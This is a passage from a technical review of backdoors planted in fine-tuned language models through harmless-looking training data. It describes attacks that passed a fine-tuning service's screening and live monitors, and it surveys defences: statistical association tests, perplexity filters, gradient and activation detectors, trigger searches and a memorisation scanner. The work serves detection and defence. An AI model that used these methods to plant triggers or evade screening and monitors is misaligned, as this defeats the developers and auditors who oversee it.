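They then carried out two attacks of this kind through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, aiming to make GPT-4o answer harmful multiple-choice questions correctly. OpenAI's screening accepted the training data. With no monitor on the live exchanges, the fine-tuned models correctly answered 98.4% of 61 held-out questions about one subject and all 39 about another.

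Davies and colleagues also built two monitors, one to find violations of OpenAI's rules and one to find anything unusual. With both running, the models still answered between 82% and 100% of the questions correctly without being flagged. The same monitors worked better against two earlier attacks that disguised harmful text in a code, reducing their success rates to between 16% and 34%.

This shows that some attacks can pass any pointwise defence that tolerates normal traffic, but not that every attack with harmless training data will. Whether a given benign-pair backdoor meets the definition is therefore a separate question.

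In the attacks by Davies and colleagues, the live exchanges look harmless too, so a filter on the model's answers has nothing to flag. A benign-pair backdoor produces an openly harmful answer when somebody uses the trigger, so an auditor can still check live answers. Davies and colleagues consider a customer who fine-tunes a model and then misuses it, whereas a backdoored model may reach users who know nothing about the trigger.

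Their main experiments also allowed harmful text inside the training questions, which a benign-pair backdoor does not use. But they repeated the attacks with no harmful text anywhere in the training data. Without monitors, GPT-4o answered between 69% and 98% of the questions correctly, depending on the attack and the subject. This is the closest of their results to a benign-pair backdoor, and it is consistent with Kong and colleagues' finding that training data without any harmful content can lead to harmful behaviour later.

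Multiple-choice answers are a modest harm, since a choice among four options conveys two bits of information. Davies and colleagues expect the approach to extend to free text but did not test this, and they don't consider the approach the most practical attack available. Kong and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence about benign-pair backdoors, in which the model writes out its answers in full.

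### How services describe their screening

Davies and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its data screening as it stood in early 2025. The service rejected a dataset if it "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or if it attempted to create model outputs that violate them. They read this as pointwise detection with a limit on the number of bad examples. In symbols, the service would reject a file of $n$ pairs when

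$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[s(z_i) \ge \tau\right] > m$$

where the bracket counts 1 for each flagged pair and $m$ is the number that the service tolerates. The sum runs over the whole file, but it only adds up separate judgements, so moving the trigger from one question to another leaves it almost unchanged.

The wording about attempts to create forbidden outputs is broader. Taken literally, it covers a benign-pair backdoor, because such a dataset is an attempt to produce harmful answers. The company can cite it to reject the file once someone has recognised the attempt, but it doesn't help anyone detect one.

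Microsoft's check of uploaded data also works only if the data contains harmful content. A service may run other checks that it doesn't publish, but based on the published descriptions, a customer's dataset can pass the screening and still contain a benign-pair backdoor. A buyer who learns that a file passed can conclude only that it contains little or no harmful content.

### What screening can still catch

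Screening can stop a benign-label backdoor if the filter scores the questions and has high enough recall on them. If an attacker plants 200 pairs, a filter with 95% recall leaves 10, well below the 50 or so that the Llama models needed in *The 'Sure' Trap*. A filter with 70% recall leaves 60, which may be enough for the backdoor to work.

Deleting every pair with a harmful question would also remove the refusals that developers add for protection. A service would do better to delete only pairs that have a harmful question and an answer other than a refusal. This rule still judges each pair alone, and it separates the planted pairs from the protective ones. It also limits attackers to the benign-pair attack, and in *The 'Sure' Trap* the version without harmful questions succeeded far less often.

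An odd trigger is another weak point. A meaningless string in the middle of a question about ferns contains nothing harmful for a guardrail model to flag, but a person would probably notice it, and a test for unlikely text might too. The pointwise argument doesn't cover such a string, because honest customers' data would hardly ever contain it. The definition by Davies and colleagues doesn't cover it either. Its likelihood condition applies only to the model's answers, but it also requires the exchange to be naturally occurring.

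In the DuoGuard experiments, the trigger was a short artificial string, and DuoGuard checked for harmful content. The results therefore don't show that the same datasets would have passed a check for strange text, or that an ordinary phrase would have been as effective a trigger. When Kong and colleagues replaced their trigger with randomly chosen strings, the backdoor became much less reliable, especially on GLM-4-9B and InternLM-3-8B, so the choice of trigger affects the outcome. An auditor who finds no odd strings has ruled out the kind of trigger with the best evidence behind it, but this search would miss a common phrase used as a trigger.

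The pointwise argument doesn't rule out detection over many examples. In the invented file, counting would reveal 100 pairs with both the phrase and the form, compared with the 12 expected by chance, but the auditor doesn't know which phrase or form to count. Davies and colleagues limit their claim to defences that keep no record from one example to the next. They point out that training sets can be very large and that attackers could make comparisons between examples harder, but they did not test a detector that makes such comparisons.

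## Testing the training data as a whole

A fine-tuning service or a buyer of data can compare the training examples with each other. This section starts with the checks that take the least computation, which need only a record of sources and some counting. The later checks run every pair through a model.

### Where each example came from

For every pair, the auditor records who supplied it and when, its original source, and whether a person or a model wrote it. The auditor also puts exact and near copies of a pair into one group, because the later tests treat each pair as separate evidence and would otherwise count the same evidence more than once.

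The record is useful once another check has flagged certain pairs. Suppose 20 suspicious pairs in a file of 1,000 all come from one contributor, who supplied 40 in total. If 20 pairs were drawn at random from the file, the probability that all of them came from this contributor would be about 4 × 10⁻³¹. That rules out coincidence, but there may be an innocent reason. For example, somebody who wrote all the pairs about ferns would also have written all the pairs with the word "frond". Still, the auditor can read the contributor's other 20 pairs and, if in doubt, leave out all 40.

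### Odd strings

The oldest text-based check looks for words that don't belong. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

If a model gives each token in a 20-token question a probability of 0.1, the question has a perplexity of 10. Inserting one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity to about 17, if the other tokens stay as predictable. In a 200-token question, the same insertion raises it only to 10.6. ONION, a method from 2021, therefore deletes each word in turn and treats a word as suspicious if deleting it sharply lowers the perplexity.

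*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION against four backdoors in Llama-2-7B that made the model add a malicious link to its answers. Three of the triggers were inserted words or sentences. On one set of factual questions, ONION cut the rate at which these triggers produced the link to below 6%. On three other sets, the rate stayed above 50% in eight of nine cases. The fourth trigger was a biblical style of writing, and it still worked at least 92% of the time on every set. ONION also deleted useful words, and on one set the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about ten percentage points.

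These backdoors were all planted with harmful data. But a perplexity check on the questions doesn't use the answers, so it should find the same trigger about as easily in harmless pairs. The trigger in Kong and colleagues' experiments was an odd string, so the check is worth running, but it will also flag names, code and typing errors.

### One association test in full

Suppose a file has 1,000 harmless pairs, and a marker (a word or short phrase) appears in 20 of the questions. Of the answers to those 20 questions, 19 have the same opening, as do 100 of the other 980 answers.

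| | Answer has the opening | Answer lacks it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question has the marker | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Question lacks it | 100 | 880 | 980 |
| Total | 119 | 881 | 1,000 |

The lift is the rate of the opening among marked pairs divided by its rate in the whole file:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{19/20}{119/1000} = \frac{0.95}{0.119} \approx 8.0$$

A lift of 1 would mean no association, and the auditor would then expect about 2.4 marked pairs (20 × 0.119) to have the opening.

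Lift alone can mislead, because a word that occurs once, in a pair with the opening, has a lift of 8.4. The auditor also needs to know how easily chance could produce the table. If the marker has nothing to do with the opening, the 20 marked pairs are like 20 pairs drawn at random from the file. Fisher's exact test adds up the probabilities of drawing 19 or 20 with the opening:

$$p = \sum_{k=19}^{20} \frac{\binom{119}{k}\binom{881}{20-k}}{\binom{1000}{20}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-17}$$

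The auditor didn't know the marker beforehand and had to try 50,000 candidate words, some of which will look striking by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, which gives about 6 × 10⁻¹³. If the auditor had also tried each word against 1,000 different openings, the corrected value would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still strong evidence of an association.

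A version of this test already exists for classifiers. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, scored each word $a$ against each label $y$ by

$$z = \frac{\hat p(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}}$$

where $\hat p(y \mid a)$ is the share of examples with the word that have the label, $p(y)$ is the label's share of the whole file, and $n$ is the number of examples with the word. If the opening counts as a label, the marker above scores $z \approx 11.5$. The exact test is safer for rare words. A word that occurs once, with the opening, scores $z \approx 2.7$, which a normal table puts at about 0.3%, although the true probability is 11.9%.

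He et al. removed every training example that had both an extreme word and the label it pointed to. On four datasets, this removed all the examples in which the attacker had inserted rare words or a fixed sentence. However, the attacker had planted 20% of the examples in each dataset, and each dataset had either two or four possible labels. An auditor of question-answer pairs usually has far fewer planted examples to detect and must decide which features of an answer to treat as labels.

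### Styles, topics and other shared features

The test weakens when the trigger is a style or a topic, because the auditor has to find the marked questions with a classifier, which makes mistakes, instead of searching for a word. Suppose the 20 planted questions share a style, and the classifier flags 16 of them but also 98 of the other 980. If the opening appears in the answers to 15 of the 16 and 10 of the 98, the flagged group has 25 openings in 114 answers. The lift drops from 8.0 to 1.8, and the p-value rises to about 0.0009. That would be convincing if the auditor had suspected this style from the start, but after a search through 100 styles and topics, the corrected p-value is about 0.09.

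Word scores can still detect some styles. In one attack that He and colleagues tested, the trigger was a grammatical pattern with no fixed word. Using word scores, they still found about 99% of the planted examples on three datasets and 74% on the fourth, presumably because the pattern made certain words more common. Using scores based on the position of words in the parse tree, they found 89–99%. Again, 20% of the examples were planted.

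The answers may share a feature other than their opening, or in addition to it, as in Kong and colleagues' full method. The auditor can count other features, such as length, layout, number of steps or closing words, but has to think of them first.

Common features are also harder to use. If 600 of the 1,000 answers have a feature, the lift can't exceed 1.7. Even if all 20 marked answers have it, the p-value is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is not significant after correcting for 50,000 words.

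### Innocent associations

Ordinary data contains many associations as strong as the one in the worked example. For example, if a company's support staff answer every question about a product from the same template, the product's name predicts the opening of the answer almost perfectly. A small p-value is evidence against chance, but the association may still have an innocent cause.

The same 1,000 pairs could come from a file with 100 customer complaints, where staff open 95 of the replies with the same apology. The marker is a product name that occurs in 20 of the complaints and nowhere else. The apology opens 19 of the 20 replies to complaints with the name, and 76 of the 80 replies to complaints without it. Both rates are 95%, so once the auditor knows that a question is a complaint, the name doesn't help predict the apology. The apology also opens 24 of the replies in the remaining 900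 pairs, so the totals match the table.

An auditor should therefore repeat the test within each kind of question and each source. An association that disappears within these groups probably comes from a template. But if the trigger is a topic, grouping by topic hides it, so the auditor also has to ask whether each group's form of answer makes sense. It makes sense for answers to complaints to contain an apology, but there would be no similar reason for questions about ferns to all have one form of answer when questions about roses didn't.

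Deleting every pair with a strong association is a poor substitute for this work because it can also delete clean pairs. When He and colleagues removed examples containing words with extreme associations, they lost between 0% and 26.5% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset and the attack.

Training data may create a harmful association by accident. For example, if a support template opens with an eager promise to help, the product's name could come to weaken refusals as a planted trigger would. The auditor can test a trial model with and without the name before knowing whether anyone intended the association.

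### How few planted pairs the test can find

The power of the test depends mainly on the number of planted pairs rather than their share of the file. If the 20 marked pairs were in a file of 100,000 instead of 1,000, they would make up only 0.02% of it. The test would still detect them. If the opening were as common in the other pairs as before, the p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, slightly smaller than for the original file.

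With very few pairs, the test fails however perfect the association is. After correcting for 50,000 words, an auditor who wants less than a 5% chance of any false alarm needs a p-value below 10⁻⁶. In a file of 1,000 pairs, the smallest number of marked pairs that can reach this, if all of them have the feature, depends on how common the feature is:

- 3 marked pairs, if 10 answers in the file have the feature
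- 7 marked pairs, if 119 answers have it
- 27 marked pairs, if 600 answers have it

These numbers are encouraging because the benign-label backdoor in *The 'Sure' Trap* needed about 50 planted pairs. If other attacks need about as many, the test will usually have enough evidence to detect a trigger word. It may not have enough to detect a style trigger, as the earlier example with 20 pairs showed.

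If a trigger is also a common phrase, ordinary questions that contain it dilute its link to the planted opening. Suppose 2,000 ordinary questions in the file of 100,000 contain the phrase, along with the 20 planted ones. The opening then follows the phrase in about 11.0% of pairs, against 10.2% elsewhere, and no test would detect that difference. But the backdoor should also be hard to learn, because the model is trained on the same 2,020 pairs, and most of them contain the phrase without the opening.

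The main difficulty in large files is the number of innocent associations. They become more statistically significant as the file grows, so the auditor gets a long list and must sort it by lift, by source, and by whether the link makes sense.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Two methods from 2018 use a model's activations, so the tester doesn't have to name a word or feature to look for. Both start by training a classifier on the suspect data. If the classifier has learned a backdoor, it may process the planted examples differently from others with the same label.

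Activation clustering takes the activations of all examples with one label, usually from the last hidden layer, and splits them into two groups. An unusually small or compact group is suspicious. Spectral signatures instead look for the direction in which the activations vary most. If $h_i$ is the activation for example $i$, $\bar h$ the average for the label, and $v$ that direction, the score is

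$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Planted examples get high scores if the trigger causes much of the variation. If ordinary differences in subject cause more of it, the method ranks examples by subject instead.

Neither spectral signatures nor clustering is reliable on text. When He and colleagues compared defences for classifiers, a method based on spectral signatures missed between 51% and 81% of the planted examples and wrongly flagged 21% to 50% of the clean ones. Clustering missed less than 8% of the planted examples in five of the six tests on two datasets, but at least 99% in every test on a set of news articles.

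Question-answer pairs have no labels, so activations can't be compared within each label. Later methods instead group all the examples in the file. CUBE clusters their activations, and GraCeFul clusters their gradients, which describe how each example would change the model. When Zhao and colleagues tested both on language models, GraCeFul found 88–100% of the planted examples. CUBE found nearly all of them but also flagged many clean examples. Both did worse when planted examples were very rare or in the majority, and neither could run on the smallest files. None of these tests used harmless planted data.

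### GradSentry

GradSentry, published in May 2026, scores each example by the shape of its gradient and doesn't form groups. It uses the model as it is before the fine-tuning in question. For each pair, it computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the output layer, the matrix $W$ that turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For an answer of $T$ tokens, this gradient is

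$$G = \nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution at position $t$, $e_{y_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ is the hidden state. To save time, the method keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns.

It then finds the 16 largest singular values of the reduced matrix, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, which measure how strongly the gradient acts along 16 separate directions. It turns them into shares of their total and computes the normalised spectral entropy:

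$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16} \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is 0 if one direction accounts for the entire total and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. It is 0.30 if one direction has 85% and the others have 1% each, and 0.94 if one has 25% and the others have 5% each.

Zhao and colleagues expect planted examples to have high entropy because each one teaches both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. To separate planted examples from the rest, the method draws a smooth curve of the entropy distribution, finds the peaks closest to 0 and to 1, and sets the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve doesn't have two clear peaks, the threshold is 0.7.

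The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four sets of factual questions, with planted examples making up 10% of each training file. The four triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words in several parts of the input, and biblical style. GradSentry found every planted example in all 16 combinations of question set and trigger, and the models trained on the remaining data never produced the malicious link. It also found every planted example when the proportion varied from 1% to 90%, and when the attacker knew the method. Six other models with 6 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern on one of the datasets, though with different thresholds.

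False positives varied more. On files with nothing planted, GradSentry wrongly flagged 10.6% of the examples in one dataset and 0.6% or less in the other three. The average was 2.8%, compared with 26.6% for CUBE and 20.6% for GraCeFul. When 10% of the examples in the difficult dataset were planted, they made up only a little over half of those flagged. Scoring takes 20–50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model, or less than a minute for 1,000 examples.

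All of this evidence comes from harmful-data backdoors, and there are two reasons to doubt that it carries over to benign-pair ones. The first is answer length. A sum of $T$ such products has at most $T$ singular values above zero, so a three-token answer can't have an entropy above log 3 / log 16, or about 0.40. The best thresholds for Llama-2 were between about 0.75 and 0.82, which an answer of a few tokens can't reach. The four datasets have mostly short answers, and the attacker lengthened the planted ones with a fixed sentence containing a link, so some of the separation between clean and planted examples may reflect length. The answers in a benign-pair file are probably all long, so the clean ones might have high entropy too. An auditor can check this by plotting entropy against answer length.

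The other reason applies even if length doesn't matter. Each pair's score depends only on that pair and the original model, and the rest of the file affects only the threshold. Like a pointwise filter, GradSentry could therefore find planted pairs that are unusual in themselves, but not a connection that only appears when pairs are considered together.

### SCOUT

SCOUT does combine evidence from many examples. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, first train a small temporary classifier on a balanced part of the suspect data. They then delete each word $w$ from each example $x$ and measure how much the score $f$ for the target class $c$ drops:

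$$S(w, x, c) = f(x)[c] - f(x \setminus w)[c]$$

SCOUT averages this drop over all examples of the class that contain the word. It treats words whose average lies above a chosen percentile as suspected triggers and removes the examples of that class that contain them. A planted word tends to have a large effect every time it appears, even if it fits its context, so SCOUT is better suited than a perplexity check to triggers such as "fever" in medical data, one of the test cases.

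On three standard classification datasets, with 5–10% of the examples planted, SCOUT lowered the success rate of rare-word triggers from above 90% to between 3% and 24%. Triggers based on style still worked in 42–67% of cases. The "fever" trigger fell from 69–96% to 25–31%, depending on the model. These figures come from models trained on the cleaned data. Afane and colleagues don't report how many planted examples SCOUT found or how many clean ones it removed. Because SCOUT uses a percentile threshold, it will flag some words even in a clean file.

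The tests include one case of open-ended answers, a medical chatbot in which words related to eyesight triggered a recommendation for a particular provider. SCOUT lowered the backdoor's success rate in all seven models, the largest of which had about a billion parameters, but in six of them the backdoor still worked in 23–52% of cases. Afane and colleagues describe open-ended generation as largely unexplored. The chatbot learned to repeat planted recommendations, which may look harmless. A benign-pair backdoor that removes refusals instead produces answers unlike any in its training data, and there are no reported tests of SCOUT on such a backdoor.

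The formula also requires a target class. For question-answer pairs, an auditor could train a small trial model and measure how much deleting a word from the question lowers the probability that the answer has the shared feature. This would test whether a model learns the association found in the counts, but the auditor would still have to specify the feature.

### Ranking harmless data by its effect on safety

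Another group of methods asks which harmless examples do most to weaken refusals. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, start from the effect of one training step. If the model takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, its loss on another example $z'$ falls by approximately

$$\ell(z'; \theta) - \ell(z'; \theta') \approx \eta\, \langle \nabla \ell(z), \nabla \ell(z') \rangle$$

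If $z'$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer, a large value means that training on $z$ makes that answer more probable. They average the gradients of ten such examples to get $g_{\text{harm}}$, average those of the same requests with safe answers to get $g_{\text{safe}}$, and rank each harmless example by

$$\text{score}(z) = \langle g(z), g_{\text{harm}} \rangle - \langle g(z), g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

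using only the first ten tokens of each answer.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, made it answer 66.5% of harmful requests. With 100 random examples the rate was 13.0%, and with 100 openly harmful ones it was 65.8%. Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or mathematics. The format of the answers itself seems to matter, since rewriting the answers of 100 random pairs as lists raised the rate to 55.5%.

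Two successors use activations instead. LARF, by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, finds the layer whose weights most affect how often the model refuses. It then ranks examples by whether their activations there resemble harmful answers more than refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, compute a direction $v$ that leads from refusals to compliance, and score a training pair by

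$$\text{CSS} = (h' - h) \cdot v$$

where $h'$ is the average activation over the training answer and $h$ the average over the answer that the model would have given by itself. In practice they estimate $h$ from the last token of the question.

Zhang and colleagues compared these rankings on Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned the model on either the 1,000 highest-ranked or the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples of a dataset, then measured how many requests from a standard set of harmful requests it answered. If a ranking is good, the model answers many of them after training on the highest-ranked examples and few after training on the lowest-ranked.

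| Ranking | Alpaca, top | Alpaca, bottom | Dolly, top | Dolly, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.5% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Guardrail model's score | 25.0% | 13.5% | 84.5% | 54.5% |
| Gradients (He and colleagues) | 29.5% | 6.5% | 85.0% | 43.0% |
| LARF | 32.0% | 1.0% | 86.0% | 3.5% |
| DataShield | 51.5% | 1.0% | 86.5% | 0.0% |

Even a guardrail model's scores carry some information about harmless data, but the examples they ranked lowest in Dolly, another instruction dataset, still did more damage than random ones. LARF and DataShield separate the highest- and lowest-ranked examples much better. Removing the riskiest fifth of a file doesn't make it safe, though. After DataShield removed that fifth from 10,000 Dolly pairs, Llama-3-8B trained on the rest still answered 56.5% of the harmful requests, down from 77.5%.

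Unlike the other detectors, these methods were developed for harmless data. But their main experiments measure a general loss of refusals, with no trigger, and the methods would probably miss an effect that appears only with a trigger. Like GradSentry, they score each pair separately with the original model, which hasn't yet learned the trigger. If the planted answers have an unusually compliant form, they may rank high because of it, but they would be mixed in with honest lists and sums, and the ranking wouldn't show that a particular word goes with them.

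The association test could still be used when the auditor can't name a feature to count, such as a particular opening. The auditor would instead mark the 100 top-ranked pairs out of 1,000 and test whether any word occurs too often in their questions. If 15 of the 20 questions with a certain marker are in that group, where chance would put two, the exact test gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻⁷ after correction for 50,000 words. The studies don't report how this would perform against a benign-pair backdoor, and it would fail if the planted answers ranked no higher than ordinary ones.

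## Searching a model for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads a model without its training data can send the model as many requests as they like and read its weights and activations, but they can't count phrases or rank examples in the data.

To find a trigger that removes refusals, an auditor looks for a string that sharply raises the attack success rate when added to harmful requests. Testing one string is easy, but Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives 16 billion strings of two tokens and 2 × 10¹⁵ of three, so the auditor has to narrow the search. They can try a limited pool of strings, use gradients to find better ones, or get the model to repeat text from its training data and look for the trigger there.

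### Trying a pool of strings

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues tested a pool search on their ToxScreen benchmark. They had started from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and planted several kinds of backdoor. Some remove refusals, some make answers negative in tone, and some make the model label harmful requests as safe. The search has three steps:

1. Pick about 24,000 tokens at random from the model's vocabulary and add the planted trigger to them.
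2. Insert each candidate into about 150 requests that played no part in training.
3. Rank the candidates by how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. For backdoors that remove refusals, it ranked first on Llama-3.1-8B (97% success rate) and OLMo-3-7B (87%), but 345th on Qwen3-4B. The low rank may be due to a weak backdoor, since even the strongest refusal backdoor on Qwen3-4B succeeded on only 22% of triggered requests.

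An auditor would have a harder task than Hughes and colleagues, who knew the trigger and put it into the pool themselves. A pool of 24,000 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would contain a given one-token trigger about 19% of the time, and could not contain a longer one. They also inserted each candidate at the position the trigger had in training, which an auditor would have to guess. Their results show that ranking can pick a trigger out of a pool, but not how often an auditor's pool would contain it.

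Testing the whole vocabulary would cover one-token triggers, but it would take 128,000 × 150, or about 19 million, answers for each position. An auditor can avoid most of these by first testing every token on ten requests, which takes 1.3 million answers, and keeping those that succeed on at least six. A trigger that works 80% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing this first round. An ordinary token with a 5% success rate passes about three times in a million, so the whole vocabulary would produce less than one false candidate on average.

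A trigger that is a topic is easier to find than one that is an exact string. In some of the models, the planted questions referred to one politician in various ways. On Llama-3.1-8B, the names of two other politicians also set off the backdoor, in up to 97% of requests. An auditor whose pool includes a few names from each of many subjects might therefore find a topic trigger without testing its exact words. If the trigger is a writing style, it can't go into the pool as a string, so the auditor would have to rewrite the test requests in each style and compare the success rates.

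The refusal backdoors in these tests were all planted with harmful data. But a pool search depends only on how the finished model behaves, so it should also find a trigger planted with benign pairs if the trigger is in the pool and raises the success rate far enough. The rates of over 70% that Kong and colleagues reported would be high enough on a model that otherwise refuses.

If the backdoor's only fixed target is a harmless opening, the auditor can also add each candidate trigger to harmless questions and count how many answers begin with the same few words. The planted pairs teach the model to produce the opening when a harmless question contains the trigger, so the trigger should still have that effect in the finished model. If the most common opening accounts for 15% of answers without the candidate and 95% with it, the candidate is worth investigating further.

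This test doesn't require the auditor to judge harm, and there is no obvious reason why a random token that only disturbs refusals would make all the openings alike. But a product name from a support template would also make them alike, so the auditor must also check whether the candidate weakens refusals. The idea follows from how benign-pair data works, but it still needs experimental support.

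### Optimising a string by gradient

A program can also start from an arbitrary string and improve it. The usual aim is to make a cooperative opening $o$ as probable as possible over a set of harmful requests:

$$\min_c \; -\sum_x \log P(o \mid x, c)$$

The gradient of this sum estimates which token swaps would help most. The program tests a batch of swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. Hughes and colleagues also tried a version that lowers the model's internal refusal signal instead of aiming at an opening. All their gradient searches returned decoys instead of the planted trigger.

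This is probably because many strings can produce the opening, and the formula doesn't favour the planted one. A long trigger that works only as a whole is especially hard to find, because a string with two of its five tokens may score no better than a string with none, in which case the gradient can't guide the search.

A gradient search for strings that produce a cooperative opening could find the trigger of a benign-pair backdoor, but it could also find decoys, which have the same effect without having been planted. Testing the strings on harmless questions wouldn't expose the decoys, because a string optimised to produce an opening will probably produce it after any question. A successful search shows that the model's refusals are easy to break, which is also true of many clean models.

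### Separating triggers from decoys

Decoys are a problem in a pool search too. On Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, the median candidate other than the trigger succeeded on 53% of requests. A token with that success rate would pass the ten-request test about 45% of the time, so a search of the whole vocabulary would leave the auditor with tens of thousands of candidates. On Qwen3-4B with a backdoor in its safety labels, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so a high rank there is no evidence that a candidate is the trigger.

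Some of these decoys may be artifacts of the scoring, because the pool search used a refusal classifier. An auditor should rescore the best candidates with a judge that checks whether the model's answers actually help.

Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that breaks so easily is unusual, but this doesn't prove it has a backdoor, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

To separate triggers from decoys, they use the model's curvature, or second derivatives. They start with a number that measures how strongly the model is inclined to refuse:

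$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h_\ell(\theta, x), \hat d \,\rangle$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and a chosen position, and $\hat d$ is a direction of length 1 associated with refusal. They then measure how the dependence of $B$ on the weights changes when the input changes slightly:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \|M\|_{\text{op}}$$

The operator norm $\sigma_1$ is the greatest factor by which the matrix $M$ can stretch any input change. The score for a candidate $c$ compares this number with and without the candidate in the request:

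$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

With one weight and one input number, $M$ is an ordinary mixed derivative. If $B = \theta x$, $M$ equals 1. If a trigger bypasses most of the weight's effect, so that $B = 0.2\,\theta x$, $M$ falls to 0.2, and $\rho$ is also 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expect a planted trigger to lower $M$ in this way because it routes the computation around the part of the model that produces refusals.

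Their results fit this expectation. Among candidates that succeeded on at least 30% of requests, most decoys had a ratio above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers fell below it. But the description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so a candidate with a ratio of 0.75 would count as a planted trigger under the 0.80 cut-off but not under the 0.70 one. For the planted triggers, the plot behind the result also shows only one point per model size, averaged over the kinds of backdoor, which can hide individual triggers with high ratios.

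The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. With a billion weights and 100,000 input numbers, $M$ would have 10¹⁴ entries. Hughes and colleagues avoid writing out $M$ by repeatedly computing its product with vectors, and they use only the weights in the last few layers. Each candidate still takes several passes through the model, so the method is more practical for a shortlist than for a whole vocabulary.

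An auditor should use the ratio $\rho$ to decide which candidates to examine first, but should not discard those with high ratios. This caution is particularly important for a benign-pair backdoor that fixes only the opening of the response. Kong and colleagues found that such models often began cooperatively and then went back to refusing, so their refusal mechanism may have remained active. If it did, $\rho$ could stay high and the real trigger would look like a decoy.

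### Making the model repeat its training text

A fine-tuned model may have memorised some of its training examples, including those with the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the scanner that Microsoft built on this idea and announced in February 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. The model often writes out a whole training example, with both question and answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
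2. Remove duplicates, group the outputs by the short runs of characters they share, and keep the largest group. Take the runs that recur in at least a third of its outputs and join them into longer strings where they overlap.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, add each piece to a few questions, and measure three signals inside the model. Keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Add these ten to more questions and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

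The three signals form a weighted sum, averaged over the questions, and a low total is suspicious:

$$L(c) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}$$

The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the question. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the question, which makes this term small. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the model's average uncertainty about each of the next $S$ tokens, with penalties for candidates that make it stop at once or repeat one token. It falls when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The divergence term is

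$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it gives them with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The term becomes more negative as the candidate makes the usual answer less probable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two harmful behaviours. In the first, the trigger makes the model repeat a hostile sentence. In the second, it makes the model write code with security flaws.

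| Behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile sentence | Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Hostile sentence | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Hostile sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Hostile sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Hostile sentence | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Hostile sentence | Two models from a public repository | 2 | 2 |
| Flawed code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
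| Flawed code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner found the trigger in 36 of 41 models with the hostile sentence and 5 of 6 with flawed code. In three of the five misses with the hostile sentence, it ranked pieces of that sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models when it checked for a fixed answer, although one candidate on a clean Llama-2 model came close to triggering one. Thirteen models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18.

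Recovering only part of the trigger is often enough for the scanner. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Fragments set off the backdoor less often in the Phi-4-mini models. Where fragments work, testing a pool of single tokens has some chance of exposing a longer trigger.

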